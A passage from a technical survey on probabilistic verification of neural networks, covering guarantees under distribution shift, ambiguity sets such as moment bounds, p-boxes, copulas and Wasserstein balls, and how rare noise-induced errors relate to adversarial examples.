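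They tested this on a simulated quadcopter and an unstable oscillator, adding more noise to the simulator to create the "real" system. For the quadcopter, they multiplied the noise variance by 1.8 and 2.2. The last two columns show how often the error in the shifted system stayed below the threshold.

| System | Guaranteed probability | Shift allowed for | Estimated shift | With the allowance | Without it |
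|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, variance × 1.8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, variance × 2.2 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, all three guarantees failed. The oscillator lost about 21 percentage points, about as much as the estimated shift allows, so the total variation bound is not always pessimistic. The quadcopter's complete reachable set still contained every test trajectory in both cases, even without the allowance, because the worst-case analysis of the small network had made the set larger than necessary. This hid the failure of the threshold.

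A smaller violation probability also leaves less room for shift. No threshold can guarantee 95% if the shift may be 5% or more, because Q could put 5% of its probability on errors larger than any in the sample. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, make the reachable sets smaller by fitting the widened region to the directions in which the errors vary most. For a 27-dimensional model of a car's powertrain, they guarantee 95% for shifts of up to 4% by using the 9,902nd smallest of 10,000 scores instead of the 9,501st. In both papers, their experiments with a 99.99% guarantee assume no shift. With a total variation allowance, that guarantee would be possible only for shifts below 0.01%.

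Conformal prediction can avoid this loss if the density ratio between P and Q is known, because a weighted version then corrects for the shift, as *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes. Box splitting can similarly reuse its certified regions under a new distribution. The paper instead uses a score that the starting states and the controller affect only through the model's error, so a change in either matters only if it changes that error.

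Conformal guarantees concern how much probability a set holds, and *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set with the right probability need not be geometrically close to the true reachable set. This matters for Wasserstein shifts, because a set may hold 95% of the probability with much of it just inside the edge, where a small movement would push it out.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, allow for a shift by fitting a region for each time step to sampled trajectories and to every copy of them perturbed by up to R. They bound the probability that some perturbation within R takes a new trajectory outside the regions. If the Wasserstein-1 distance between the original and shifted distributions is at most μ, the probability of leaving the regions under the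 shifted distribution is at most this bound plus μ/R, because at most a fraction μ/R of the trajectories can move further than R. This is the earlier argument with plain distances in place of squared ones. In the running example with μ = 0.1, it gives a bound of 4.6% at best.

They tested the bound on a system with two state variables over 25 time steps, fitting the regions to 1,000 trajectories and repeating the experiment five times. They then moved the means slightly, increased the standard deviations of the starting state and the noise by about 5%, and drew 3,000 new trajectories. They bounded the resulting Wasserstein distance by 0.0243. For all three region shapes, trajectories left the regions at a rate below the theoretical bound. The experiment tested only one mild shift, not the worst one at that distance. Keeping the shift term below 10% also requires a clearance R at least ten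 times the size of the shift, and the regions must grow accordingly.

Classifiers often receive inputs in use without correct labels, so nobody can compute the scores of those inputs directly. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on the classifier's predicted labels instead. They derive a lower bound on the resulting coverage from the classifier's loss on the original data and the size of the shift, measured by Wasserstein distance. On three image datasets, their method recovered part of the coverage lost to the shift, but it produced larger sets of possible labels.

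### Can anyone know the size of the shift?

Every bound in this section needs a limit on the shift. Nobody can measure in advance how inputs will change, so that limit may be no better founded than P itself. Weber and colleagues say that estimating divergences such as the Hellinger distance from data remains largely an open problem. One obstacle is that any finite sample has a Hellinger distance of 1, the maximum, from any continuous distribution, so comparing a sample directly with a continuous P is useless.

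Hashemi and colleagues (2024) make the estimation easier by comparing distributions of a single number, the prediction error, instead of whole trajectories. This works because the shift in any quantity computed from the inputs is never larger than the shift in the inputs. For a neural network, comparing the distributions of the margin under P and Q is enough. But Hashemi and colleagues needed 300,000 trajectories from both systems to estimate the distance, and they could generate them only because the "real" system was also a simulation.

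Someone with 300,000 independent inputs from actual use can test the network on them. If there are no violations, the 3/n rule limits the violation probability to 10⁻⁵, while a total variation distance of 0.15 would allow 15%. Estimating a distance is therefore rarely the best use of real inputs. A limit on the shift is more useful when it comes from elsewhere. For example, a hospital may know how common each disease is in its region before it has any scans, which gives the Hellinger distance for a change in class frequencies. A sensor's data sheet may state how far its readings can drift.

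It also helps to ask how large a shift the conclusion can withstand, which doesn't require forecasting the actual shift. To keep the violation probability in the running example below 0.1%, the shift must stay within the following limits.

| Kind of shift | Largest shift that keeps Q(U) below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 |
| Density ratio | 3,500 |
| Chi-squared | 3.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.007 |
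| Wasserstein-2 (from the bound above) | 0.04 |
| Every mean lower by the same amount | 0.19 standard deviations |

An engineer can compare each limit with what is known about the system. For example, a drift of 0.19 standard deviations in every feature moves the mean of the sum by 1.9 of the sum's standard deviations. Since 1,000 recent inputs are enough to estimate that mean to within about 0.06 standard deviations, regular checks on the sum would catch the drift long before it mattered.

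A total variation shift of 0.001 is harder to notice, since it may mean only that one input in 1,000 now comes from a new, unsafe source. By the same 3/n rule, ruling out such a rate takes about 3,000 violation-free inputs, and those inputs alone would support the 0.1% limit, whatever P was.

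## Can one bound cover a whole family of input distributions?

An ambiguity set is a set of input distributions that a single bound must cover. Given such a set, a verifier looks for an upper bound on the violation probability that holds for every distribution in the set, and some verifiers also give a lower bound. An engineer who doesn't know the exact input distribution can specify only what is known, such as a range for each mean.

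In the running example, suppose the 100 features are independent and Gaussian, with means between −0.1 and 0.1 and standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.1. The worst distribution in this set gives every feature the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation. The sum then has mean −10 and standard deviation 11, and the violation probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 480 times the original figure.

The worst distribution is easy to find here because the margin is linear. For a real network, the verifier usually has to bound the worst case without finding it. The range it reports may be wide because the violation probability varies widely across the set of distributions, or because the analysis is loose. More computation can reduce only the part of the width that comes from loose analysis.

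### Only the mean and covariance

Suppose we know that the 100 features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but nothing else. Their sum S has mean 0 and variance 100. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, bounds the violation probability as follows:

1. Pick any c ≥ 0. Whenever S ≤ −50, the square (S − c)² is at least (50 + c)².
2. The average of (S − c)² is 100 + c².
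3. The probability that S ≤ −50 is therefore at most (100 + c²)/(50 + c)², which is smallest at c = 2, where it equals 104/2,704 = 1/26, or 3.8%.

No better bound is possible, because S can be −50 with probability 1/26 and 2 otherwise. This distribution has mean 0 and variance 100, and an arbitrarily small change moves the low value below −50. The features can still be uncorrelated, because the rest of their variation can cancel in the sum.

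The bound is about 130,000 times the Gaussian figure, but it covers cases the Gaussian model misses. The Student t features with 3 degrees of freedom (0.16%) and the features with a shared size and random signs (0.11%) have the same mean and covariance, so the bound applies to both. The bound also changes little with small errors in the moments. If the true variance of the sum is 110 and its mean is −0.6, the bound rises only from 3.8% to 4.3%.

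Covering a whole family of distributions requires the most extra margin when the violation probability is small. Certifying a violation probability of 10⁻⁶ from the mean and variance alone requires an average margin 1,000 standard deviations above zero, compared with 4.75 if the margin is known to be Gaussian.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, extend this kind of reasoning to nonlinear networks. Their method has three steps:

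1. Find an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, the quantity (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) has an average of n, whatever the distribution. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds n/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, so the points where it is no larger than n/(1 − p) form a suitable ellipsoid.
2. Compute an ellipsoid that contains every output the network can produce from the first one.
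3. If the second ellipsoid lies in the safe region, the violation probability is at most 1 − p for every distribution with this mean and covariance.

The second step is a worst-case analysis and involves no probabilities. A ReLU neuron with input x and output y satisfies y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. A suitably weighted sum of these relations gives a quadratic expression that is never negative for values the neurons can actually take. The condition that the input lies in its ellipsoid gives another such expression. A solver looks for weights that make the sum of the two expressions at most 1 − q, where q is a quadratic function of the network's output. Since the sum can't be negative, q ≤ 1, which places the output in an ellipsoid. Choosing the weights to make this ellipsoid as small as possible is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with reliable solvers.

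The input ellipsoid gives loose bounds when there are many inputs. In the running example it is a ball of radius √(100/(1 − p)), and the margin stays positive throughout a ball only if its radius is below 5. That would require 1 − p to exceed 4, which is impossible for a probability, so the method certifies nothing, although Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 3.8%. The bound is loose because the ellipsoid limits deviations in all 100 directions, when only one affects the margin. With two inputs and a margin five standard deviations from zero, the bound would be 8%.

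Fazlyab and colleagues also give a smaller ellipsoid for Gaussian inputs, which they use in their only experiment. The experiment covers random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, at a probability of 95%. Without the Gaussian assumption, the axes of the input ellipsoid would be 2.6 times as long at that probability and 33 times as long at 99.99%.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) keeps the semidefinite program but replaces the ellipsoid's probability with a measure of severity, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). CVaR at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Kishida requires it to be at most zero for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. If the loss is the negative of the margin, this condition also implies a violation probability of at most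 ε.

Kishida's inputs can satisfy a linear condition instead of lying in an ellipsoid, which avoids the waste. In the running example, the worst possible average margin over the worst fraction ε of inputs is

50 − 10√((1 − ε)/ε),

which is zero at ε = 1/26, exactly Cantelli's figure. At ε = 1% it is −49.5, so one input in 100 could miss the requirement by a wide margin. When the input condition is restricted to a particular ellipsoid, Kishida proves that the safe sets are the same as those of Fazlyab and colleagues.

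The semidefinite program contains a matrix with one row for each input, one for each hidden neuron, and one extra. Wang and Tsiotras tested BaB-prob on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 256 neurons, for which this matrix would have 2,321 rows. The number of weights can also grow with the square of the layer width.

### Bounds on each feature's distribution

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of cumulative distribution functions that bounds every distribution considered possible for a variable. If a feature is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean between −0.1 and 0.1, its cumulative distribution function lies between Φ(x − 0.1) and Φ(x + 0.1), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. An interval is also a p-box. If we know only that a feature lies between −1 and 1, the lower function jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, and the upper function does so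 at x = −1. P-boxes can therefore describe inputs where some features have known distributions and others have only known limits.

A p-box can be built from data without assuming a shape for the distribution. With 10,000 inputs, the p-box is the 95% band described earlier, ±0.014 around the observed cumulative distribution function. But this band allows a feature to take arbitrarily low values 1.4% of the time. If the running example's 100 features are independent and have no lower limit, at least one could do so in about 75% of inputs, and each such input could be a violation. A known lower limit on each feature would reduce this figure considerably.

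Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda use interval Dempster–Shafer structures to calculate with p-boxes in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*. Such a structure is a finite list of intervals, called focal elements, each with a probability. It does not specify how the probability is spread within an interval. The probability of any event is at least the total probability of the intervals inside it and at most the total probability of the intervals that intersect it. For example, a uniform distribution from −2 to 2 becomes the intervals [−2, 0] and [0, 2] with probability 0.5 each, or a longer list of shorter intervals.

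Their small example is a network with inputs x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

z₁ = h₁ − h₂, z₂ = h₁ + h₂.

The output is unsafe if z₁ ≤ −2 and z₂ ≥ 2. Suppose both inputs are uniform and independent, with two focal elements each. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Combining the intervals of x₁ and x₂ gives four intervals for x₁ − x₂, which are [−2, 1], [−3, 0], [0, 3] and [−1, 2]. Each has probability 0.25, the product of two probabilities of 0.5.
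2. Merging them in pairs keeps the list short and leaves [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], with probability 0.5 each.
3. Applying ReLU gives [0, 1] and [0, 3] for h₁. The result for h₂ is the same.
4. Both h₁ and h₂ depend on x₁ and x₂, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A rule that allows for any dependence gives [−3, 1] and [−1, 3] for z₁, again with probability 0.5 each.

Only the first interval for z₁ contains values of −2 or less, so the probability that z₁ ≤ −2 is between 0 and 0.5. More focal elements tighten the bounds, but in the table they stay wide when the dependence between the inputs is unknown.

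| 100 focal elements per input, uniform inputs | Probability that z₁ ≤ −2 | Probability that z₂ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, independent inputs | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.52 |
| Intervals, unknown dependence | 0 to 0.26 | 0 to 1 |
| Exact value, whatever the dependence | 0 | 0.25 |

The event z₁ ≤ −2 requires h₂ to exceed h₁ by at least 2, which is possible only if x₂ = 1. The event z₂ ≥ 2 occurs exactly when x₁ ≥ 1. Each event depends on only one input, so dependence between the inputs doesn't affect its probability. The bounds therefore widen from [0.05, 0.52] to [0, 1] entirely because the analysis is loose, and the widening is not evidence that this network is sensitive to correlated inputs.

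Uncertainty about the marginals does matter here. Suppose x₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66, truncated at ±2. The probability that z₂ ≥ 2 then ranges from 2.3% to 6.4%, and no analysis can give a narrower range without more information about x₁.

### Zonotopes instead of intervals

Intervals are loose because they ignore how the neurons in a layer vary together. In the first layer of the small network, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between −3 and 3. These two intervals define a square with an area of 36, but the pair can only take values in a region with an area of 16.

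A zonotope can represent the smaller region exactly. A zonotope is the set of points c + Γε, where c is a centre, Γ is a matrix and every entry of ε ranges from −1 to 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. When the input to a ReLU neuron ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the method encloses the neuron's output in a band of slope u/(u − l) and adds an entry to ε for the position within the band.

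Goubault and colleagues build a zonotopic Dempster–Shafer structure from every combination of one focal element per input. Each combination is a box whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its focal elements. They pass each box through the network as a separate zonotope and compare the result with the specification. With 100 focal elements per input, the small network needs 10,000 zonotopes. The method takes 0.026 seconds and bounds the first probability between 0 and 0.0014 and the second between 0.25 and 0.26.

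They also ran the method on ACAS Xu with the input distribution used for ProbStar, a Gaussian truncated at three standard deviations. For property 2, they divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which gives 600,000 zonotopes. The table compares four of the nine networks. ProbStar's approximate version encloses the output sets, but both it and the exact version only estimate the sets' probabilities.

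| Network | Zonotopes (guaranteed) | ProbStar, approximate | ProbStar, exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 2.0% (46 s) | 0.0003% to 5.3% (207 s) | 0.0019% (1,424 s) |
| 2-2 | 0.4% to 8.1% (48 s) | 2.0% to 9.4% (299 s) | 3.5% (2,103 s) |
| 3-1 | 1.7% to 8.8% (44 s) | 3.1% to 7.3% (203 s) | 4.5% (1,086 s) |
| 3-7 | 0.006% to 13.6% (44 s) | 0.2% to 7.5% (331 s) | 0.4% (2,598 s) |

The ProbStar times come from the ProbStar paper, which used a slightly faster computer, so the zonotopes' speed advantage is somewhat larger than it looks. The zonotopes' probability intervals are about as wide as those of the approximate ProbStar method, and none of them was enough to confirm a violation probability below 1%. Choosing the number of intervals per input also took some manual work. An automatic procedure that starts with one interval per input and refines the most influential ones bounded the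 violation probability for network 1-6 between 0 and 2.8% in 112 seconds.

These experiments use a single, fully specified Gaussian, so they measure how loose the analysis is, not how much the ranges widen to cover a family of distributions. The ranges would be wider still if the inputs were p-boxes containing more than one distribution.

The method also assumes independent inputs, because it multiplies their probabilities. The zonotopes don't rely on this assumption, so when the dependence between inputs is unknown, one could keep them and search for the joint distribution with the given marginals that puts the most probability on boxes not proved safe. For ACAS Xu this would be a linear program with 600,000 variables and 146 constraints, which should be feasible. Goubault and colleagues haven't done this, and list combining zonotopes with general dependence as future work.

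### Sampling from a p-box

Ordinary sampling draws from a single distribution, but a p-box contains infinitely many. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) replace the p-box with a covering, a finite collection of samples dense enough to represent everything the p-box allows. They pass these samples through the network and prove that a dense enough covering represents the output uncertainty accurately, with a bound on the error.

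This guarantee depends on the density of the covering, whereas SAVER has a small probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample. A covering generally needs far more points as the number of inputs grows. Chwiałkowski and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, both as a verifier and to estimate how much of the width of the zonotope intervals is due to loose analysis. Samples are useful for that estimate because any violation probability they show to be possible must lie inside the true range, and the zonotope interval must contain that range.

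### Unknown dependence

If events A and B have probabilities a and b and nothing is known about their dependence, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b). For two events with a probability of 50%, it can be anything from 0 to 50%. Independence would make it 25%. The same limits apply to every copula C of n features:

max(0, u₁ + … + uₙ − n + 1) ≤ C(u₁, …, uₙ) ≤ min(u₁, …, uₙ).

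These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Step 4 of the small example used them in the form of a rule for sums. If X + Y ≤ s, then for any a either X ≤ a or Y ≤ s − a, so

Pr(X + Y ≤ s) ≤ Pr(X ≤ a) + Pr(Y ≤ s − a).

The verifier picks the value of a that gives the smallest bound. When it adds many variables one after another, the errors accumulate. For the 100 Gaussian features of the running example, this rule gives an upper bound of 100%, although the violation probability is at most about 70% under any dependence, by the averaging argument in the section on independence.

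A verifier can compute tighter bounds if it knows the copula of the inputs and tracks how each layer changes it. Goubault and colleagues use the input copula to calculate the probability of every combination of focal elements. They then record which output intervals each combination maps to, which also captures the dependence that the network creates. With 100 focal elements, this narrows the bounds on the probability that z₂ ≥ 2 in the small network from [0.05, 0.52] to [0.23, 0.27].

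The improvement isn't reliable. With truncated Gaussian inputs and only ten focal elements, the copula method gives a range of 0 to 0.98, compared with 0 to 0.27 for plain intervals. A ReLU neuron sends all negative inputs to zero, which creates a lump of probability there, and below that lump the copula is not unique. The method avoids the problem by merging all focal elements that reach zero or below, which loses a lot of information. Goubault and colleagues also note that the intervals get looser with depth. They applied the copula method to networks of one to eight layers that imitate the braking rules of a European train control system. These networks use sigmoid functions, which don't create such lumps.

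The same three researchers allow the copula itself to be uncertain in *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification*. An imprecise copula consists of a lower function Q₁ and an upper function Q₂, and the true copula may be any copula between them. These bounds can range from a single known copula to the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which allow every copula. The marginals are also more flexible than before, because each focal element has a range of probabilities instead of one number.

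For two inputs, a known copula C gives the cell from a to b on one input's probability scale and from c to d on the other's a probability of

C(b, d) + C(a, c) − C(a, d) − C(b, c).

The method gets an upper bound by putting Q₂ in the two positive terms and Q₁ in the two negative ones, and a lower bound by swapping Q₁ and Q₂. The true probability lies between these bounds, so summing them over the cells gives sound bounds for every distribution in the set.

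The range can be very loose. Suppose each of two inputs has four focal elements with a probability of 25% each, and nothing is known about how the inputs depend on each other. For the cell where both inputs fall in their second focal element, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.25 − 0 − 0 = 75%. The true maximum is 25%, because each input falls in its second focal element only 25% of the time.

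The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. With only ten focal elements per neuron, a layer of 50 neurons has 10⁵⁰ cells, and every linear layer multiplies the number of focal elements. The paper proves that the method is sound but leaves implementation and benchmark tests to future work.

### Independent noise of unknown shape

Berrada and colleagues avoid the problem of dependence by assuming that the noise in different pixels is independent, without fixing its distribution. Their task is to detect images unlike those in the training data. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives every label a probability below a threshold. For every allowed noise distribution, the expected probability of each label on an unfamiliar image must stay below that threshold.

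The noise in each pixel must stay within ±0.04 and satisfy

E[e^(tω)] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2) for every t, with σ = 0.1.

Under this condition, called sub-Gaussianity, the noise ω has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

Berrada and colleagues derive their bound with a generalised form of Lagrangian duality. The exact problem is to maximise a label's expected probability over all allowed noise distributions, under the constraint that each layer's distribution follows from the one before. They attach a function to each constraint and add the resulting penalty to the objective. Any choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, and the problem splits into a separate maximisation for each layer. For the layers between the first and the last, the maximisation is over single points instead of distributions.

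The function for the first layer determines how much information about the noise distribution the verifier uses. If the function is linear, only the mean of the noise matters. If it also has an exponential term, the verifier needs the average of an exponential function of the noise, which the sub-Gaussian condition bounds. This step multiplies the averages for separate pixels, as in the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality, so it requires the noise to be independent across pixels.

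The measure was a certified AUC, a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the detector gives higher confidence to a random familiar image than to a random unfamiliar one. The network had 9,972 neurons and was trained on handwritten digits.

| Method | Information used about the noise | Certified AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Limits only | 5.4% | 228 s |
| Linear functions | Limits and mean | 5.6% | 890 s |
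| Linear and exponential functions | Limits, mean, sub-Gaussian tails and independence | 23.2% | 988 s |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the exponential term, and almost none from knowing the mean. But random guessing would give an AUC of 50%, so even the best certificate doesn't show that the detector is useful.

The experiment also provides less information about unknown tails than its set-up suggests. By Hoeffding's lemma, any mean-zero noise within ±0.04 satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = 0.04. Berrada and colleagues chose σ = 0.1, so the condition excludes only noise with a nonzero mean. Setting σ to 0.04 would describe the same set of distributions and give a certificate at least as strong. The assumption that matters is independence between pixels. The earlier example of a coin toss that controls every pixel meets both the bound and the sub-Gaussian condition if the pixels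 move by 0.04, but independence excludes its joint distribution from the set.

### Balls around a distribution

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance θ of a central distribution P, so it allows for errors in the marginals and the dependence at once. In the running example, a ball of radius 0.1 raises the largest violation probability to 0.27%, as the previous section showed. But this ball excludes even the Gaussian distribution in which every pair of features has a correlation of 0.01, which is at a distance of 0.41 from P.

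Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, pass a whole ball through a nonlinear function:

1. They divide the input space into regions and move all the probability in each region to a single point. The average distance moved bounds the Wasserstein distance between P and this discrete distribution.
2. They apply the function to each point, which is exact because there are finitely many.
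3. They compute a radius for a ball around the resulting discrete distribution that is guaranteed to contain the output distribution for every input distribution in the original ball.

They prove that the error from using discrete points can be made as small as the user likes, and they also apply the method repeatedly to systems that evolve over time. The method outputs a distance, which the argument from the previous section converts into a violation probability.

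The main obstacle is the number of points needed. The largest system in the experiments had ten dimensions. For the 100 independent Gaussian features, a result from information theory implies that N points can't come closer to P than a Wasserstein-2 distance of 10 · N^(−1/100). With a million points, that distance is 8.7, and reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 10²⁰⁰ points. The method may need far fewer when the network responds to only a few combinations of the inputs, as the linear margin does. Other researchers use the same kind of ball to plan the motion of robots and vehicles, as in *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026).

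### Width and cost

The table shows the largest violation probability in the running example for different ambiguity sets, and how much computation the matching method needs on real networks.

| What the set fixes about the 100 features | Largest violation probability | Cost of a method for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, sub-Gaussian with σ = 1 | at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 988 s for 9,972 neurons (Berrada and colleagues) |
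| Independent, Gaussian, means lower by up to 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | One zonotope per box, 600,000 for five inputs (Goubault and colleagues) |
| Within a Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.1 of independent Gaussians | 0.27% | Number of points grows quickly with dimension (Figueiredo and colleagues) |
| Mean and covariance | 3.8% | Semidefinite program with a matrix row per neuron (Fazlyab and colleagues, Kishida) |
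| Gaussian marginals, any dependence | about 70% | Exponential in the neurons per layer (*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification*) |
| Mean and variance of each feature | 80% | Not tested on networks |

The last figure comes from Cantelli's inequality with the sum's largest possible variance, 10,000. That figure is reached when all features are equal, taking the value −0.5 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%. Knowing the exact shape of every marginal, as in the line above, reduces the bound only from 80% to about 70%. Knowing the covariances but not the shapes reduces it to 3.8%.

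For a linear margin, the user doesn't need the full covariance matrix, because the variance of the sum gives the same 3.8% and is much easier to estimate.

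## What does the bound say when an adversary chooses the inputs?

The ambiguity sets in the previous section all restrict the input distribution, but an adversary who can send any input is not bound by those restrictions. If the unsafe set contains even one point, the adversary can send that point every time, and the network then violates its specification with probability 1. This is true whether P(U) is 5% or 10⁻¹². Only a proof that the adversary can reach no unsafe input rules out the attack, and the next section covers such proofs.

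The unsafe set can be easy to find even when the violation probability is tiny. In the running example, setting every feature to −0.51 causes a violation. Finding one by sampling from P would take about 3.5 million draws on average. Someone who can see the margin needs only about 100 queries, because changing one feature at a time reveals every coefficient. For real networks, a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) works similarly, moving the input in small steps that increase the network's error while keeping it within a chosen distance of the original.

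### Adversaries with limited control

The violation probability becomes informative again when the adversary controls only part of the process that produces the input.

The weakest adversary can only make repeated attempts, for instance by submitting the same photograph many times and hoping that sensor noise will cause an error. If each attempt is an independent draw from P, the chance of at least one violation in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the violation probability. In the running example, this chance is 25% for a million attempts and 94% for ten million. Lowering p and limiting the number of attempts both defend against this adversary.

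A stronger adversary shifts the input before the noise is added, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign that a noisy camera then photographs. Suppose the shift has a 2-norm (ordinary length) of at most r. In the running example, the adversary does best by lowering every feature by r/10. This moves the sum's mean r standard deviations closer to a violation, so the violation probability becomes Φ(r − 5).

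| Length of the shift | Change in each feature | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | −0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.13% |
| 3 | −0.3 | 2.3% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 50% |

The first rows match the drifting sensor described earlier, except that the adversary chooses the direction. A shift of length 5 in a random direction would raise the violation probability to only about 4 × 10⁻⁶ on average, because most of the shift would cancel in the sum.

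An even stronger adversary sees the noisy input before shifting it, and succeeds whenever that input lies within r of the unsafe set. Seeing the noise gives no advantage when the margin is linear, because the best direction to shift is always the same, but it can help a great deal for other unsafe sets.

### Rare does not mean distant

In the running example, a typical draw from P has length 10, because its 100 squared features average 1 and so sum to about 100. The nearest violation is only 5 away from the mean, half as far as a typical safe input. Random noise rarely produces a violation because only its component in one direction matters, and on average that component accounts for a hundredth of the noise's squared length.

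The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to unsafe sets of any shape. Let X be a vector of independent standard Gaussian features, and let U be any set with probability p. Then

Pr(X lies within r of U) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

The two sides of the inequality are equal when U is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), as in the running example. If the noise has standard deviation σ, r/σ replaces r.

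The inequality holds for any network, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of features. If the violation probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ under this distribution, at least half of all draws lie within a distance of 5 of a violation. With 3,072 features, a typical draw has length 55, so for at least half of the draws the distance to a violation is at most about one-eleventh of that length. The bound grows slowly as the violation probability falls. At 10⁻¹², half of all draws may still lie within 7.0 of a violation.

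However, the inequality concerns the distance from the noisy inputs, not from the input at the centre of the noise. The table shows three unsafe sets in 100 dimensions, each with a violation probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

| Unsafe set | Distance from the centre | Distance from a typical draw |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space (the running example) | 5 | 5 |
| All inputs more than 13.7 from the centre | 13.7 | 3.7 |
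| All inputs less than 6.7 from the centre | 0 | 3.3 |

In the last row, the network fails on the original input and on everything near it. A probabilistic verifier with this input distribution almost never detects this, because nearly all the noise has a length close to 10 and therefore lands far from the original input.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Researchers used this geometry to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network fail. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) linked the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error for a simple artificial dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on image classifiers.

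If a linear classifier errs on a fraction μ of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal CDF. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54.

To see whether neural networks behave similarly, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to the linear prediction of 2.33σ. The network that deviated most had been through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and its errors were further away than predicted.

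A second experiment used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to estimate the median distance from a copy to the nearest error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality, so the networks could not have become much more robust on noisy images without also making fewer errors on them.

The linear prediction estimates how far errors lie from the original image but does not bound that distance. For a photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error of that class at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

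Handwritten digits were an exception. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes but classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Resistance to one kind of small change therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in noise.

Newer networks still show a large gap between accuracy under random noise and accuracy under attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on 229 networks, including vision transformers. Its figures for one network design on CIFAR-10 use noise drawn uniformly between −0.03 and 0.03 for each input value. The last column uses AutoAttack, a strong standard collection of attacks.

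| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noisy copies classified correctly | Images with a violation probability of at most 1% | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

The third and fourth columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. After training with noise, about 95% of those images would meet a 1% tolerance, but none of them withstood the attack. Across the datasets and architectures tested, networks trained on random noise had almost no resistance to strong attacks.

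A linear margin shows why the gap can be this wide. If it weights all 3,072 values equally, moving every value by 0.03 in the worst direction changes the margin by 96 times its standard deviation under the noise. A margin four standard deviations above zero is therefore very unlikely to fall below zero under the noise, but the attack can easily push it there.

### Randomised smoothing

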